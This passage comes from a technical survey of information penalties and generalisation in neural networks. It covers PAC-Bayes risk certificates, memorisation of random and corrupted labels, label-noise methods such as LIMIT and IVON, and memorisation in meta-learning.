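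| Weight cost in nats | Per training example | Bound with the square root | Sharper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.08 | 22.4% | 13.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.83 | 66.6% | 61.0% |
| 500,000 | 8.33 | 206% | 99.98% |

The bound on test error depends on the weight cost per training example. If the network makes no training errors, the sharper bound is 1 − exp(−weight cost/N), ignoring the small logarithm. When the weight cost equals the information in ten-class labels, 2.30 nats per example, the bound is 90%, which is the error rate of guessing, so the guarantee becomes useless once the weights could hold every label.

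### The same form as the training objective

A third version of the bound, which Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues take from work by Thiemann and others, has the same shape as the training objective. With the penalty weight β, it holds for any β above one half:

$$e(q)\;\le\;\frac{N\,\hat e(q)+\beta\left[\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+\ln\left(2\sqrt N/\delta\right)\right]}{N\left(1-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)}$$

The numerator of the bound is the expected number of training errors plus β times the weight cost, plus a constant. For a fixed β, the bound is lowest for the q that minimises the training objective with the number of errors in place of the logarithmic loss.

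The number of training errors has no useful gradient, so Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues train on a logarithmic loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They keep every class probability at or above 0.00001 and divide the loss by ln 100,000 = 11.5. On the scale of the ordinary loss, the condition β > 1/2 becomes β > 5.8, so training on this version of the bound penalises information more heavily than the β of 1 given by the coding argument.

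### Why the prior must not depend on the training data

The proof starts from networks drawn from the prior p, whose training errors are unbiased estimates of their test errors only if p is independent of the training set. If the designer could choose p after training, p could equal q and the penalty would be zero. The Inception network that memorised 50,000 random labels, with a little noise on its weights, would then get a bound of about 1%, although its test error is about 90%.

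Apart from that condition, the prior can be any distribution over the weights, as *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (2025) notes. It can be centred on the random starting weights, or on weights trained on other data.

The prior's width can also be fitted if the bound accounts for the fitting. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) picked the width from a list fixed in advance and added a term to the numerator to account for the choice. At their starting width of 0.05, this term is about 12 nats.

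### The first useful bounds for large networks

Before 2017, the available bounds on test error were vacuous for networks with more weights than training examples. Dziugaite and Roy trained fully connected networks on 55,000 MNIST images to distinguish the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They computed a bound for each network in four steps.

1. Train the network in the ordinary way for 20 epochs, until it makes almost no training errors.
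2. Centre q on the trained weights and p on the random weights from which training started.
3. Adjust the means and widths of q and the width of p, over 200,000 steps, to reduce an upper limit on the PAC-Bayes bound.
4. Estimate the training error from 150,000 networks drawn from q, and compute the sharper bound.

| Network | Weights | Weight cost in nats | Test error with random weights | Bound |
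|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 600 units | 471,000 | 5,144 | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| Three hidden layers of 600 | 1,193,000 | 7,861 | 3.2% | 20.1% |
| Two hidden layers of 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| One hidden layer of 600, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 50.3% | 135.2% |

Each bound on test error holds with probability 0.965. Using five times as many weights raised the weight cost by only two thirds, so the bound depends far less on network size than classical bounds do. Training on random labels raised the weight cost 39-fold. The bound is still about five times the actual test error, which limits what it can explain.

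Centring the prior on the starting weights avoids a large penalty. Those weights came from a Gaussian of width 0.04, cut off at twice that width. With a prior of width 0.05 centred on zero, they would add about 0.25 nats each, or nearly 120,000 nats for the smallest network in the table, before any training.

The random-label result also shows how far the weight cost can exceed the information a network needs to store. The two-class labels hold 55,000 × ln 2 ≈ 38,000 nats. After the third step the network got 11.2% of them wrong, so it needed to store only about 19,000 nats, but its weight cost was ten times that. Dziugaite and Roy remark that, ideally, the training error would have risen to nearly 50% and the weight cost fallen to nearly zero. The optimiser did not reach that solution, even though the penalty favoured it.

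### Training on the bound itself

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues started q at the prior rather than at a finished network, and trained it to minimise the bound using the gradient formulas from Bayes by Backprop. They did this on ten-class MNIST and CIFAR-10, and they call the resulting bound a risk certificate.

| Network and data | Prior centred on | Training objective | Weight cost per example | Certificate | Test error with random weights |
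|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, MNIST | Random starting weights | PAC-Bayes bound | 0.104 | 21.7% | 5.1% |
| Convolutional, MNIST | Random starting weights | Bayes by Backprop, β = 0.1 | 0.395 | 36.5% | 1.5% |
| Convolutional, MNIST | Weights trained on half the data | PAC-Bayes bound | 0.0001 | 1.55% | 1.04% |
| 15 layers, CIFAR-10 | Weights trained on 70% of the data | PAC-Bayes bound | 0.0003 | 16.7% | 14.8% |

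In the first two rows, the network with the better guarantee has more than three times the test error of the other, so someone choosing by the guarantee would pick the worse network. The other network was trained with a weaker penalty, which let it store more useful information in its weights.

The penalty contributes little to the impressive certificates in the last two rows. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained the centre of the prior on part of the data and computed the bound on the rest. On MNIST, q then moved only a few nats from the prior, and its test error of 1.04% equals that of the prior's centre. The certificate is close to what one would get by testing the prior on the 30,000 images not used to train it. Training q did help in some CIFAR-10 runs. With a prior trained on half the data, it reduced a 9-layer network's test error from 25.2% to 23.1%.

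A CIFAR-10 test in *Information on trajectories* (2026) isolates the effect of the prior's centre on the bound. The network had an error rate of 7.8%, and only the 650 weights of its last layer were random. The bound was 4,170% with the prior centred on zero and 15.3% with it centred on the trained weights. The second bound was computed on test images that had played no part in training.

García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, leave out priors learned from data because, on tasks as hard as CIFAR-10, using them amounts to splitting the data into training and test sets. With a random prior and a better training objective, they obtained an upper bound of 31.5% on the test error of a fully connected network on MNIST, barely below the 31.6% that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had reported for the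 same design.

Their best bound on CIFAR-10 test error was 73.8%, for a network of only 9,946 weights. Random guessing has an error of 90%. They call it the first non-vacuous result for neural networks on that data set, though *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) lists a 2023 bound for convolutional networks of up to 20 layers. Larger networks ended with a weight cost of zero and a vacuous bound, much like the 1993 network that had learned nothing.

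García-Pérez and colleagues conclude that the weight cost grows with the total number of weights, but a network uses far fewer independent directions. They think it "very unlikely" that the current theory will explain why deep learning works.

Even a loose certificate can help choose settings. In more than 600 MNIST runs with different settings, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found that lower certificates correlated with lower test errors. They could therefore tune without a separate validation set, as Hinton and van Camp had done with their penalty. The MNIST rows above show that comparing different objectives this way can mislead.

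### Networks without noise

All these certificates cover a network that draws new weights for every prediction. Most users want one fixed set of weights, but under a Gaussian prior the theorem gives no useful bound for fixed weights, because their weight cost is infinite. The mean weights often predict better than random draws (2.6% test error instead of 5.1% in the first row of the last table), but the certificate does not apply to them.

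A prior over a finite list of networks keeps the weight cost finite. If a code describes a network in L bits, a prior can give that network probability 2⁻ᴸ, and its weight cost is L ln 2 nats. Storing each weight in 32 bits gives the small Inception network a weight cost of 37 million nats, or over 700 for each CIFAR-10 training image, which is far too large for a useful guarantee. The network has to be compressed first, and *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) credits PAC-Bayes methods and compression with most of the strongest computable guarantees for deep networks.

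Compression has extended the bounds to much larger models. A 2022 method gave an error bound of 40.9% on ImageNet for MobileViT, an image classifier. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compresses only the change that a late stage of training makes to a language model, because the receiver already has the earlier model.

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, report the best bounds so far for language models with billions of weights. Their code describes how to retrain the model instead of listing its weights.

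1. A student model generates candidate batches of training text, using random numbers that the receiver can reproduce.
2. A teacher model, which has trained on real data, selects one batch so that it looks like a draw from the teacher.
3. The message records only which batch was selected, which takes roughly as many bits as the KL divergence from teacher to student.
4. The student trains on the batch, and the process repeats.

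The receiver can repeat every step without the teacher. The method applies to training data the trick that Havasi and colleagues used for noisy weights. The code needs about one bit per weight for models trained with a well-matched amount of data. The resulting bound is tighter than one based on rounding every weight to 4 bits, even when that rounding is assumed to cause no errors, and it tightens as the models grow. The guarantee covers the student that the code reproduces, not the teacher. Because the method uses no weight noise, the result is evidence that trained models hold little information, but not that the Gaussian penalty is a good way to limit it.

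### The average gap and the true information

Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved a parallel result for the information in the weights itself. For a loss between 0 and 1,

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[e-\hat e\big]\Big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{I(w;\mathcal D)}{2N}}$$

The left side is the generalisation gap averaged over training sets and the randomness of training. With 60,000 examples and 5,000 nats of information, the bound on this average is 20.4 percentage points, the same as in the PAC-Bayes example.

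The formula has no prior, so it avoids the excess a badly matched prior would add. In the one-weight model of Achille and colleagues, with 100 training examples and a loss between 0 and 1, the 4 nats of information would limit the gap between training and test loss to 14 percentage points. Using the weight cost instead would give a limit of over 400 points.

However, nobody can compute the information for a real network, and the result covers only the average over training sets. Xu and Raginsky also give a much weaker version for a single training set. With the same 5,000 nats and a 5% risk of failure, it limits the gap to 183 points, which is vacuous. Harutyunyan generalises the average result to the information the weights hold about a random subset of the examples, then measures information in the network's predictions instead of its weights.

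Xu and Raginsky stress that the error on new data is the training error plus the generalisation gap, and that a learner usually cannot make both small. A network whose weights stay at the prior has a weight cost of zero. If it guesses among ten classes, its training error is about 90% and the PAC-Bayes bound for 60,000 examples is 91%, so the guarantee is tight even though the network is useless. A penalty on information reduces test error only if it shrinks the gap by more than it raises the training error.

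### When the best learner has to memorise

For some data, a model with a small gap between training and test error cannot reach the best test error. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, considers data with a long tail, meaning many kinds of example that are each rare. Bird photographs, for example, vary in species, viewpoint and setting, and a training set may contain only one picture of a given kind.

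His definition of memorisation is broader than storing useless facts. For a training example i with input x and label y, it is

$$\Pr\big[h(x_i)=y_i\,\big|\,\text{trained with } i\big]-\Pr\big[h(x_i)=y_i\,\big|\,\text{trained without } i\big]$$

where h is the trained classifier. A label that the network gets right 95% of the time after seeing it, and 10% of the time otherwise, has a value of 0.85. Averaged over examples and training sets, this value equals the expected generalisation gap. Any method that guarantees a small gap therefore also limits memorisation in Feldman's sense.

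The argument for memorising concerns examples that are the only one of their kind in the training set. Some come from kinds so rare that they will hardly ever appear again, so storing their labels gains almost nothing. Others come from kinds that make up about one example in N, and storing the label corrects the prediction for all future examples of that kind. A learner that has seen only one example of a kind cannot tell which case it faces, so it does best by storing all of these labels, including some wrong ones.

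Feldman considers 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, where the frequency of the i-th most common kind is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the training examples are the only one of their kind. With ten classes, the best possible error rate is about 15%, and a learner that does not fit these one-of-a-kind examples has an error rate about 7 points higher.

This result relies on two strong assumptions. The label of a new kind of example must be hard to predict from the other kinds, and the label in the data must be the most likely one. These assumptions fail for a mislabelled example among many similar ones, because the others reveal the correct label, and memorising that example can do harm.

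There is some evidence that preventing memorisation does lower test accuracy. Differential privacy, which limits how much one training example can affect the model, prevents memorisation in this sense. Feldman cites work by Papernot and others in which it reduced test accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. These drops include the effects of the noise that differential privacy requires, so they do not isolate the effect of forgetting rare cases.

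The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports later support from experiments on images and text, but says it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical data sets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman by arguing that memorised rare cases also help a model handle new combinations of them.

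In Feldman's example, about 8,500 labels belong to kinds that appear only once, and with ten classes they contain 19,600 nats. As with random labels, the objective favours forgetting them all when β is above 1, because it does not include the benefit to future examples. If a network does store them, with no training errors and 0.39 nats per example, the sharper bound on its test error is 32%, about twice the best possible error.

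### Proofs for convex problems

Feldman's result depends on rare cases. *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar limit for problems with a convex loss, a bowl-shaped function with no separate valleys. These problems are far simpler than training a neural network.

One way of measuring information lets each example count for at most one bit. It starts with N pairs of examples, and a coin toss for each pair decides which of the two goes into the training set. The measure is how much someone who has seen all the pairs can learn about the tosses from the trained model. Under ordinary mutual information, a model that stored a single example in great detail could appear to have memorised a lot.

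Let ε be how far the learner's expected loss on new data may exceed the best possible. For some convex problems, Attias and colleagues show that every learner that reaches ε on all data sources must, on some source, reveal information of the order of 1/ε² about its training set. The learners that need the fewest examples use about 1/ε², so they reveal a constant fraction of their training set on such a source. For losses that curve upwards at least at some fixed rate, the number of examples and the information revealed are both of the order of 1/ε.

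An adversary can also use the information to recognise training examples. Attias and colleagues construct one that is shown either a training example or a new one and correctly identifies a constant fraction of the training examples with high confidence.

The same result weakens the information bounds as an explanation of generalisation. With about 1/ε² examples, the learner's true error is within ε of the best, but the bound on the gap between training and test error stays constant as ε shrinks. Roi Livni had already shown in 2023 that the ordinary mutual information grows with the number of weights in some convex problems, even though the number of examples needed does not.

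These are worst-case results. The hard data source can differ from one learner to the next, and nobody has shown that photographs or text behave like such a source. With far more than 1/ε² examples, the required information per example also falls, and the bounds become useful again. A penalty on information is therefore most likely to reduce accuracy when the training set is only just large enough for the task, which is also when Hinton and van Camp expected it to help most.

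## Experiments with random and corrupted labels

Random labels give the most precise test of the penalty, because the theory gives an exact value of β at which memorisation should stop. Datasets in which only some labels are wrong are a harder test, because the network has to learn the rule behind the correct labels and ignore the errors.

### Why memorisation should stop at β = 1

Take N random labels from ten classes. A network that gives every class equal probability has a data cost of N ln 10. If the weights hold k nats about the labels, the data cost can fall by at most k, and the weight cost is on average at least k. The total objective is therefore at least

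$$N\ln 10+(\beta-1)\,k$$

If β is below 1, this lower limit falls as k grows, so it is best to store everything. If β is above 1, the limit rises with k, so it is best to store nothing. The table shows the totals in nats for 10,000 random labels and a network that uses exactly 2.30 nats for each label it stores.

| Labels stored | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23,026 | 23,026 | 23,026 |
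| Half | 17,269 | 23,026 | 34,539 |
| All | 11,513 | 23,026 | 46,052 |

The predicted switching point does not depend on the number of examples, the number of classes or the design of the network, which makes the prediction unusually specific for deep learning.

Blier and Ollivier prove by counting that no way of storing the labels can shorten most lists of random labels by much, because there are fewer short messages than long ones. If the 60,000 labels of MNIST were random, they would take about 199,000 bits, and only about one such list in a million can be sent in a message more than 21 bits shorter. At β = 1 the training objective is the length of a message that contains the labels, so for almost every list it cannot fall more than 21 bits below its value for random guessing.

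With true labels, the threshold is higher and rises with the number of examples, as in the coin example. If storing the rule takes R nats and saves s nats on each of N labels, it reduces the total whenever β is below Ns/R. For example, storing a rule of 10,000 nats that saves 2 nats per label reduces the total when β is below 2 with 10,000 examples, and below 10 with 50,000.

### The switch in trained networks

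Achille and Soatto tested the prediction by training a small AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with random labels, using many values of β and training set sizes. To remove other influences that usually limit overfitting, they used no weight decay or data augmentation, and they used large batches of 500 to reduce the noise in the updates. They applied the multiplicative weight noise from their proofs, with one variance shared by all the weights in a filter. The log-uniform prior leaves an unknown constant in the weight penalty, but it does not affect training, so the prediction for β still applies.

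At every training set size, the network went from fitting the random labels to not fitting them near β = 1. The map of accuracy against β and training set size interpolates between the trained networks, so the boundary's position is approximate.

They then repeated the test on 10,000 randomly labelled images, with β from 0.01 to 100, using three designs: the AlexNet, a network made only of convolutional layers, and a ResNet, whose layers have shortcut connections around them. All three went from complete memorisation to almost none over a narrow range just below β = 1, and the ResNet switched closest to 1. This similarity across such different networks is good evidence for the argument, since a penalty that merely made training harder would probably have stopped memorisation at different values of β in different networks.

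The switch should come slightly below β = 1 when the penalty is only an upper bound on the information. If storing a label adds more than 2.30 nats to the penalty, memorisation stops reducing the total loss at a smaller β. At 3 nats per label, for example, the switch would come at β = 2.30/3 ≈ 0.77.

With the true labels, the same AlexNet still overfitted at β below 1, but it fitted the data without overfitting over a wide range of β above 1. Test accuracy rose with the number of training images and was highest near β = 1.

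### Three nats per random label

In a separate experiment, Achille and Soatto fixed β at 0.1, low enough for the network to memorise everything, and trained it on 30,000 images with different shares of corrupted labels. The weight cost rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels. With entirely random labels it was about 3 nats per image higher than with the true labels, close to the 2.30 nats of information in a random ten-class label.

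Comparing two networks of the same design removes the unknown constant, but each weight cost still includes an excess over the true information. The difference between the two costs equals the difference in information only if this excess is the same in both networks. There is little reason to expect that, because fitting random labels probably makes more weights matter, and each of them can add to the excess.

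In Dziugaite and Roy's MNIST experiments, random labels raised the weight cost of the smallest network by 3.6 nats per image, about five times the 0.69 nats that a random two-class label holds. Their training procedure was different, so this result is not directly comparable with the figure of 3 nats, but it shows how much the weight cost can overstate the information in the labels. The figure of 3 nats is consistent with the theory and is weak evidence for it. The switch near β = 1 is stronger evidence because it does not depend on reading the weight cost as an amount of information.

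### Random labels on MNIST with Gaussian noise

The test by Blier and Ollivier is closer to the method of Hinton and van Camp, with additive Gaussian noise, a proper prior and β = 1. Their network had three hidden layers of 200 units and could fit random labels on MNIST when trained in the ordinary way. They trained it on the variational objective, once with true labels and once with random ones, and tracked the weight cost separately from the total.

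| Labels | Total description length | Share held in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| True | Below the length of the uniform code | About half |
| Random | Settled at the length of the uniform code | None |

The uniform code gives each of the ten digits equal probability. With random labels, the weight cost fell to zero, so the final weights were pure noise from the prior. Because this prior is proper, a weight cost of zero means that the weights contain no information about the data.

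At β = 1, the theory predicts a tie between storing a label and storing nothing, but only if storing the label adds exactly 2.30 nats. Any excess favours storing nothing. The result with true labels matters just as much, because a penalty could also stop memorisation by stopping all learning, as it did in the 1993 peptide network. In this experiment, the same network learned to recognise digits under the same penalty. However, MNIST is an easy task, and Blier and Ollivier obtained much less impressive description lengths on harder data.

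### When only some labels are wrong

Real data sets usually contain some wrong labels. Harutyunyan notes that memorising them hardly affects test error in some theoretical settings but does considerable harm in typical deep learning.

In the usual experiment, each label changes with a fixed probability to one of the nine wrong classes, chosen at random. The label still carries some information about the true class, but less as the probability rises.

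| Probability of a wrong label | Nats about the true class, per label | Nats of pure noise, per label |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.30 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.51 | 1.79 |
| 80% | 0.044 | 2.26 |
| 89% | 0.0005 | 2.30 |

This is a problem for the full weight cost. With 48,000 training images and 80% wrong labels, learning the rule perfectly can shorten the message by about 2,100 nats in total. At β = 1, if the weights need more than that to represent the rule, the network gets a lower loss by learning nothing. Dziugaite and Roy's network needed 5,144 nats just to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with correct labels. However, noisier labels would also allow wider noise on the weights, which lowers the weight cost, so a network might still learn the rule.

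Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore target only the information that the weights contain about the labels once the images are known, I(w; y|x). They argue for reducing this information first because the amount of memorised label noise grows in proportion to the number of examples, so Xu and Raginsky's bound on the gap between training and test error stops shrinking as data are added.

Their theorem connects this quantity to the training error. Suppose someone knows the network's prediction for an image and wants to know the label. They need to learn whether the prediction is wrong and, if it is, which of the other k − 1 classes is the right one. With a training error rate of r, this takes at most H(r) + r ln(k − 1) nats on average, where H(r) is the uncertainty about whether a prediction is wrong. The uncertainty that remains about the label must fit within that amount:

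$$H(r)+r\ln(k-1)\;\ge\;H(y\,|\,x)-\frac{I(w;\mathbf y\,|\,\mathbf x)}{n}$$

Here n is the number of training examples and H(y|x) is the label noise, which is 2.26 nats (3.26 bits) per label when 80% of labels are wrong. The inequality gives the earlier MNIST figures, a minimum training error of 80% with nothing stored and 40.5% with one bit per label. The 80% minimum is exact for uniform noise. Two bits per label lower the minimum to 18%, and three bits lower it to 2.6%. Zero training error requires all 3.26 bits. A training error below the noise rate therefore proves memorisation.

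One experiment trained a fully connected network with four hidden layers of 512 units on MNIST with 80% wrong labels. Without memorising labels, the network could reach at most 20% training accuracy. With dropout or weight decay, tuned on validation data, training accuracy soon passed 20%, and the network then classified clean images poorly.

*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026) later reported evidence suggesting that the inequality is nearly tight in practice. The experiment trained fully connected networks on MNIST 89 times with different kinds and amounts of label noise, and measured how much information the predictions on training images contained about the noisy labels beyond what the true classes provide. This measure rose as the network reproduced more of the wrong labels, stayed near zero on new images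 with freshly drawn noisy labels, and was close to the lower bound calculated from training accuracy. Since labels affect predictions only through the weights, the measure gives an approximate lower limit on the information in the weights, while the weight cost gives an upper limit. The main results cover one network design and synthetic noise.

The experiments also showed that labels can be informative even when all of them are wrong. When every training label was incorrect, test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because the network had learned which digit each image was unlikely to be. A label that is certain to be wrong rules out one of the ten classes, which provides 0.105 nats of information.

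### Training on predicted gradients

Nobody can calculate I(w; y|x) for a real network. Labels reach the weights only through the gradients, so Harutyunyan and colleagues train the classifier on gradients that a second network predicts from the images alone, instead of estimating I(w; y|x) with noisy weights. They call this method LIMIT (short for "limiting label information memorization in training").

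1. The classifier computes its class probabilities for a batch of images.
2. The second network computes its own class probabilities for the same images, without seeing the labels.
3. The program subtracts the second set of probabilities from the first. The ordinary gradient at the output is the classifier's probabilities minus the label, so the second network's guess replaces the label.
4. Backpropagation carries this predicted gradient through the classifier and updates its weights.
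5. The program compares the predicted gradient with the real one and updates only the second network.

The second network does learn from the labels, so it could memorise them and pass them on. To prevent this, the method penalises the size of the predicted gradients. If a predicted gradient consists of d numbers with an average squared length of at most L², and the program adds Gaussian noise of width σ to each number, one update can carry at most

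$$\frac{d}{2}\ln\left(1+\frac{L^2}{d\sigma^2}\right)$$

nats about the labels. In experiments, however, the method worked about as well without the noise and trained faster, so they dropped it. Without noise the limit is infinite, and the good results that follow do not have the guarantee behind them. The size penalty still proved essential on MNIST with 80% wrong labels.

The table shows accuracy on clean test digits after training on 48,000 MNIST images. Mean absolute error is a loss function less sensitive to wrong labels than the usual logarithmic loss.

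| Training method | No wrong labels | 50% wrong | 80% wrong | 89% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.2% | 97.2% | 87.2% | 13.2% |
| Gaussian noise added to gradients | 97.1% | 97.4% | 85.3% | 11.1% |
| Laplace noise added to gradients | 96.7% | 97.6% | 74.5% | 14.1% |
| Mean absolute error | 99.1% | 98.1% | 93.2% | 17.6% |
| LIMIT (Laplace version, no noise) | 99.3% | 99.0% | 97.7% | 28.6% |

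When 89% of the labels are wrong, the 48,000 labels together contain only about 26 nats of information about the true digits, so it is surprising that any method did better than guessing.

Adding noise to the gradients, the simple way to limit information, mostly failed. It lowered accuracy by about two points when the labels were correct, barely changed it with 50% wrong labels and lowered it with 80%. Results at 80% also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 8 and 19 points. Harutyunyan and colleagues conclude that LIMIT does more than reduce information by adding noise. The comparison is weak evidence about learned weight noise, though, because they added the noise to the gradients at the output, and the objective had no weight cost to make some weights noisier than others.

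The experiments on the harder data sets used ResNets and compared LIMIT with DMI, a loss function designed to tolerate wrong labels. In pair noise, the wrong label is always a similar class, such as "dog" for a cat. Clothing1M has a million photographs of clothes from the web, in 14 classes, and about 40% of its labels are wrong. The LIMIT column gives the best of four versions, chosen by test accuracy, which slightly inflates its results.

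| Data set and label noise | Ordinary training | DMI | LIMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 92.7% | 93.0% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% uniform | 81.0% | 85.0% | 90.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% uniform | 38.8% | 38.9% | 44.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% pair | 81.8% | 89.6% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 40% uniform | 44.9% | 46.1% | 60.8% |
| Clothing1M, natural errors | 68.9% | 71.2% | 71.4% |

The gains are large for uniform noise and small for the more realistic kinds. On Clothing1M, the difference between LIMIT and DMI is well within measurement error. Pair noise contains much less information than uniform noise, so limiting memorisation helps less.

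The best versions for noisy CIFAR and Clothing1M initialised the second network from a classifier already trained in the ordinary way. On these data sets, a second network trained from scratch could give poor gradients early on and damage the classifier's starting weights.

The distance between the predicted gradient and the real one also helps find wrong labels. A randomly chosen wrongly labelled image has a larger distance than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one 99.87% of the time on MNIST with 80% uniform noise, and 91.1% of the time on CIFAR-10 with 40% pair noise.

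### Learned weight noise with wrong labels

The most direct recent test of learned Gaussian weights on corrupted data comes from Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Learning Induces Adaptive Label Smoothing*. They used IVON, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss as it trains and sets the width of each weight's noise from it:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}=N(h+\delta)$$

Here h is the average curvature per example and δ is the weight decay. This is the earlier formula for the best width at β = 1, with a prior of width 1/√(Nδ). In the CIFAR-10 experiments δ was 0.001, so for 50,000 images the prior had a width of about 0.14.

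Weight noise should help because it weakens the effect of labels that contradict the network's prediction and strengthens the effect of those that agree with it. In a two-class problem, the gradient at the output is normally the predicted probability minus the label. With noisy weights, the average probability over the noise replaces the single prediction. Suppose the network's output score is 2, which means a probability of 0.88, and the weight noise gives that score a standard deviation of 1. The average probability is then 0.84, so the size of the gradient falls from 0.88 to 0.84 if the label is 0 and rises from 0.12 to 0.16 if the label is 1. The effect nearly vanishes for confident predictions. At a score of 8, the probability changes by about 0.0002. On MNIST, IVON's adjustment was largest for oddly written digits.

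The formula does not rely on the weight cost, so it offers a second reason why the method might resist wrong labels. But once the network has confidently fitted a wrong label, the noise does little to weaken that fit.

Yang and colleagues compared IVON with label smoothing, which mixes every label with a small share of all the other classes, and with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which searches for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. They tried several strengths of each and kept the best.

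- On CIFAR-10 with uniform noise, IVON beat label smoothing and matched the best setting of SAM.
- On CIFAR-100 with 20% of labels moved to the next class, IVON was 9.1 points more accurate than the best label smoothing and 13.3 points more accurate than the best SAM.
- On Clothing1M, IVON beat label smoothing and was comparable to SAM.
- On CIFAR-10 with a different error rate for each class, IVON beat both. In the two noisiest cases, where the rates ran from 45% to 90% and from 55% to 100%, the other methods stayed at about 10%, the accuracy of guessing, while IVON still learned.

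The last result suggests that β = 1 does not stop all learning when most labels are wrong, at least for this network and prior. The other results are less clear. Yang and colleagues present IVON as needing no tuning, but on CIFAR-100 they tuned the settings of every method, including IVON's. Its accuracy there also varied by up to 10 points depending on the starting value for the curvature, about as much as its lead over label smoothing.

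They also fixed the noise widths at several values on three noisy versions of CIFAR-100, and learned widths gave higher accuracy every time. This supports learning how precisely to store each weight, but it does not isolate the effect of the weight cost. Isolating it would require comparing values of β, as Achille and Soatto did on random labels, and counting how many wrong labels the network had memorised at each value.

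## Placing the penalty on part of a meta-learning network

A KL penalty can also cover only some of a network's weights. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) used it this way for networks that have to learn new tasks after training. Penalising every weight left these networks almost as bad at new tasks as before. Penalising only the weights that stay fixed during a new task worked much better.

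### Learning a new task from a few examples

Meta-learning trains one network on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. Each task has a handful of labelled examples and some queries, which are further inputs whose labels the network must predict. In 20-way 1-shot classification, for instance, the network sees one picture of each of 20 unfamiliar characters and then classifies new pictures of them. Training lowers the loss on the queries, and the final test uses new tasks.

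*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017) introduced MAML, which learns a set of starting weights. For each task, MAML takes a few gradient steps from these weights on the task's examples, and training adjusts the starting weights so that the loss after those steps is low. A conditional neural process (CNP) uses the same weights for every task. One part of the network summarises the examples, and another predicts each label from the summary and the query.

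A network learns to use the examples only if the training tasks require it. All the tasks in the 2017 MAML experiments did. Image benchmarks usually ensure this by shuffling the labels, so that "dog" is class 1 in one task and class 4 in another, and no single function can solve every task. Yin and colleagues studied what happens when a single function can solve all the training tasks.

### Storing the tasks instead of using the examples

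The main case is pose prediction with 65 three-dimensional objects, such as aeroplanes and sofas, split into 50 for training and 15 for testing. Each object is a task. The input is a small greyscale image of the object at a random angle, and the label is its rotation from a reference pose fixed for that object. The network gets 15 labelled images and has to predict the rotation in 15 others.

The network can store the reference poses of all 50 training objects in its weights, recognise the object in the query and compute the angle directly. This gives a low training loss without using the examples, but the network then fails on a new object, whose reference pose can be determined only from the examples.

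Yin and colleagues define complete memorisation as the case where, given the query and the weights, the examples have no influence on the prediction:

$$I(\hat y;\,\mathcal D_{\text{task}}\,|\,x,w)=0$$

This differs from memorising labels, because all the labels are correct and what the network stores does help with new images of the training objects. A test on held-out images of those objects would therefore miss the problem. The network can also store these facts in few nats. A reference pose to the nearest 10 degrees takes ln 36 = 3.6 nats, so the poses of 50 objects take about 180 nats, plus whatever the network needs to recognise the objects. This total grows with the number of objects, whereas the information needed to memorise random labels grows with the number of images.

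Shuffling the labels isn't always possible. Yin and colleagues give the example of a system that suggests medication, where each patient is a task. Nobody can assign prescriptions to symptoms at random, but a network that had memorised its training patients could still ignore a new patient's medical history.

### Noise on the weights that do not adapt

The remedy splits the network into an encoder, which turns each image into a shorter list of numbers, and the remaining weights, which learn from the examples. Only the encoder's weights are noisy and penalised.

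1. Draw the encoder's weights from their learned Gaussians, as in Bayes by Backprop.
2. Encode the images of the examples and the queries.
3. Starting from the current values of the remaining weights, take five gradient steps on the encoded examples.
4. Predict the query labels with the adapted weights.
5. Update the starting values to reduce the query loss, and update the encoder's means and widths to reduce the query loss plus β times the KL divergence from a prior with mean 0 and width 1.

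In the CNP version, the encoder reduces each image to 20 numbers, and an unpenalised part of the network combines these with the labels into a summary of 200 numbers.

The network can use the query, the trained weights and the examples to make a prediction. Storing a reference pose in the encoder increases the penalty, but working it out from the examples does not. Yin and colleagues support this argument by extending Achille and Soatto's decomposition of the training loss to tasks. The overfitting term becomes the information in the weights about the training tasks beyond the underlying rule, and the penalty on the weights again limits it.

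The objective doesn't directly stop the unpenalised weights from storing the poses. They could do so if the encoder passed on enough detail to identify each object, so the method relies on the penalty to discourage the encoder from passing on that detail.

### Why a penalty on activations can fail

Yin and colleagues also tried the information bottleneck on activations. They added noise to the encoder's output z and penalised its KL divergence from a standard Gaussian, which limits how much information z can carry about the image.

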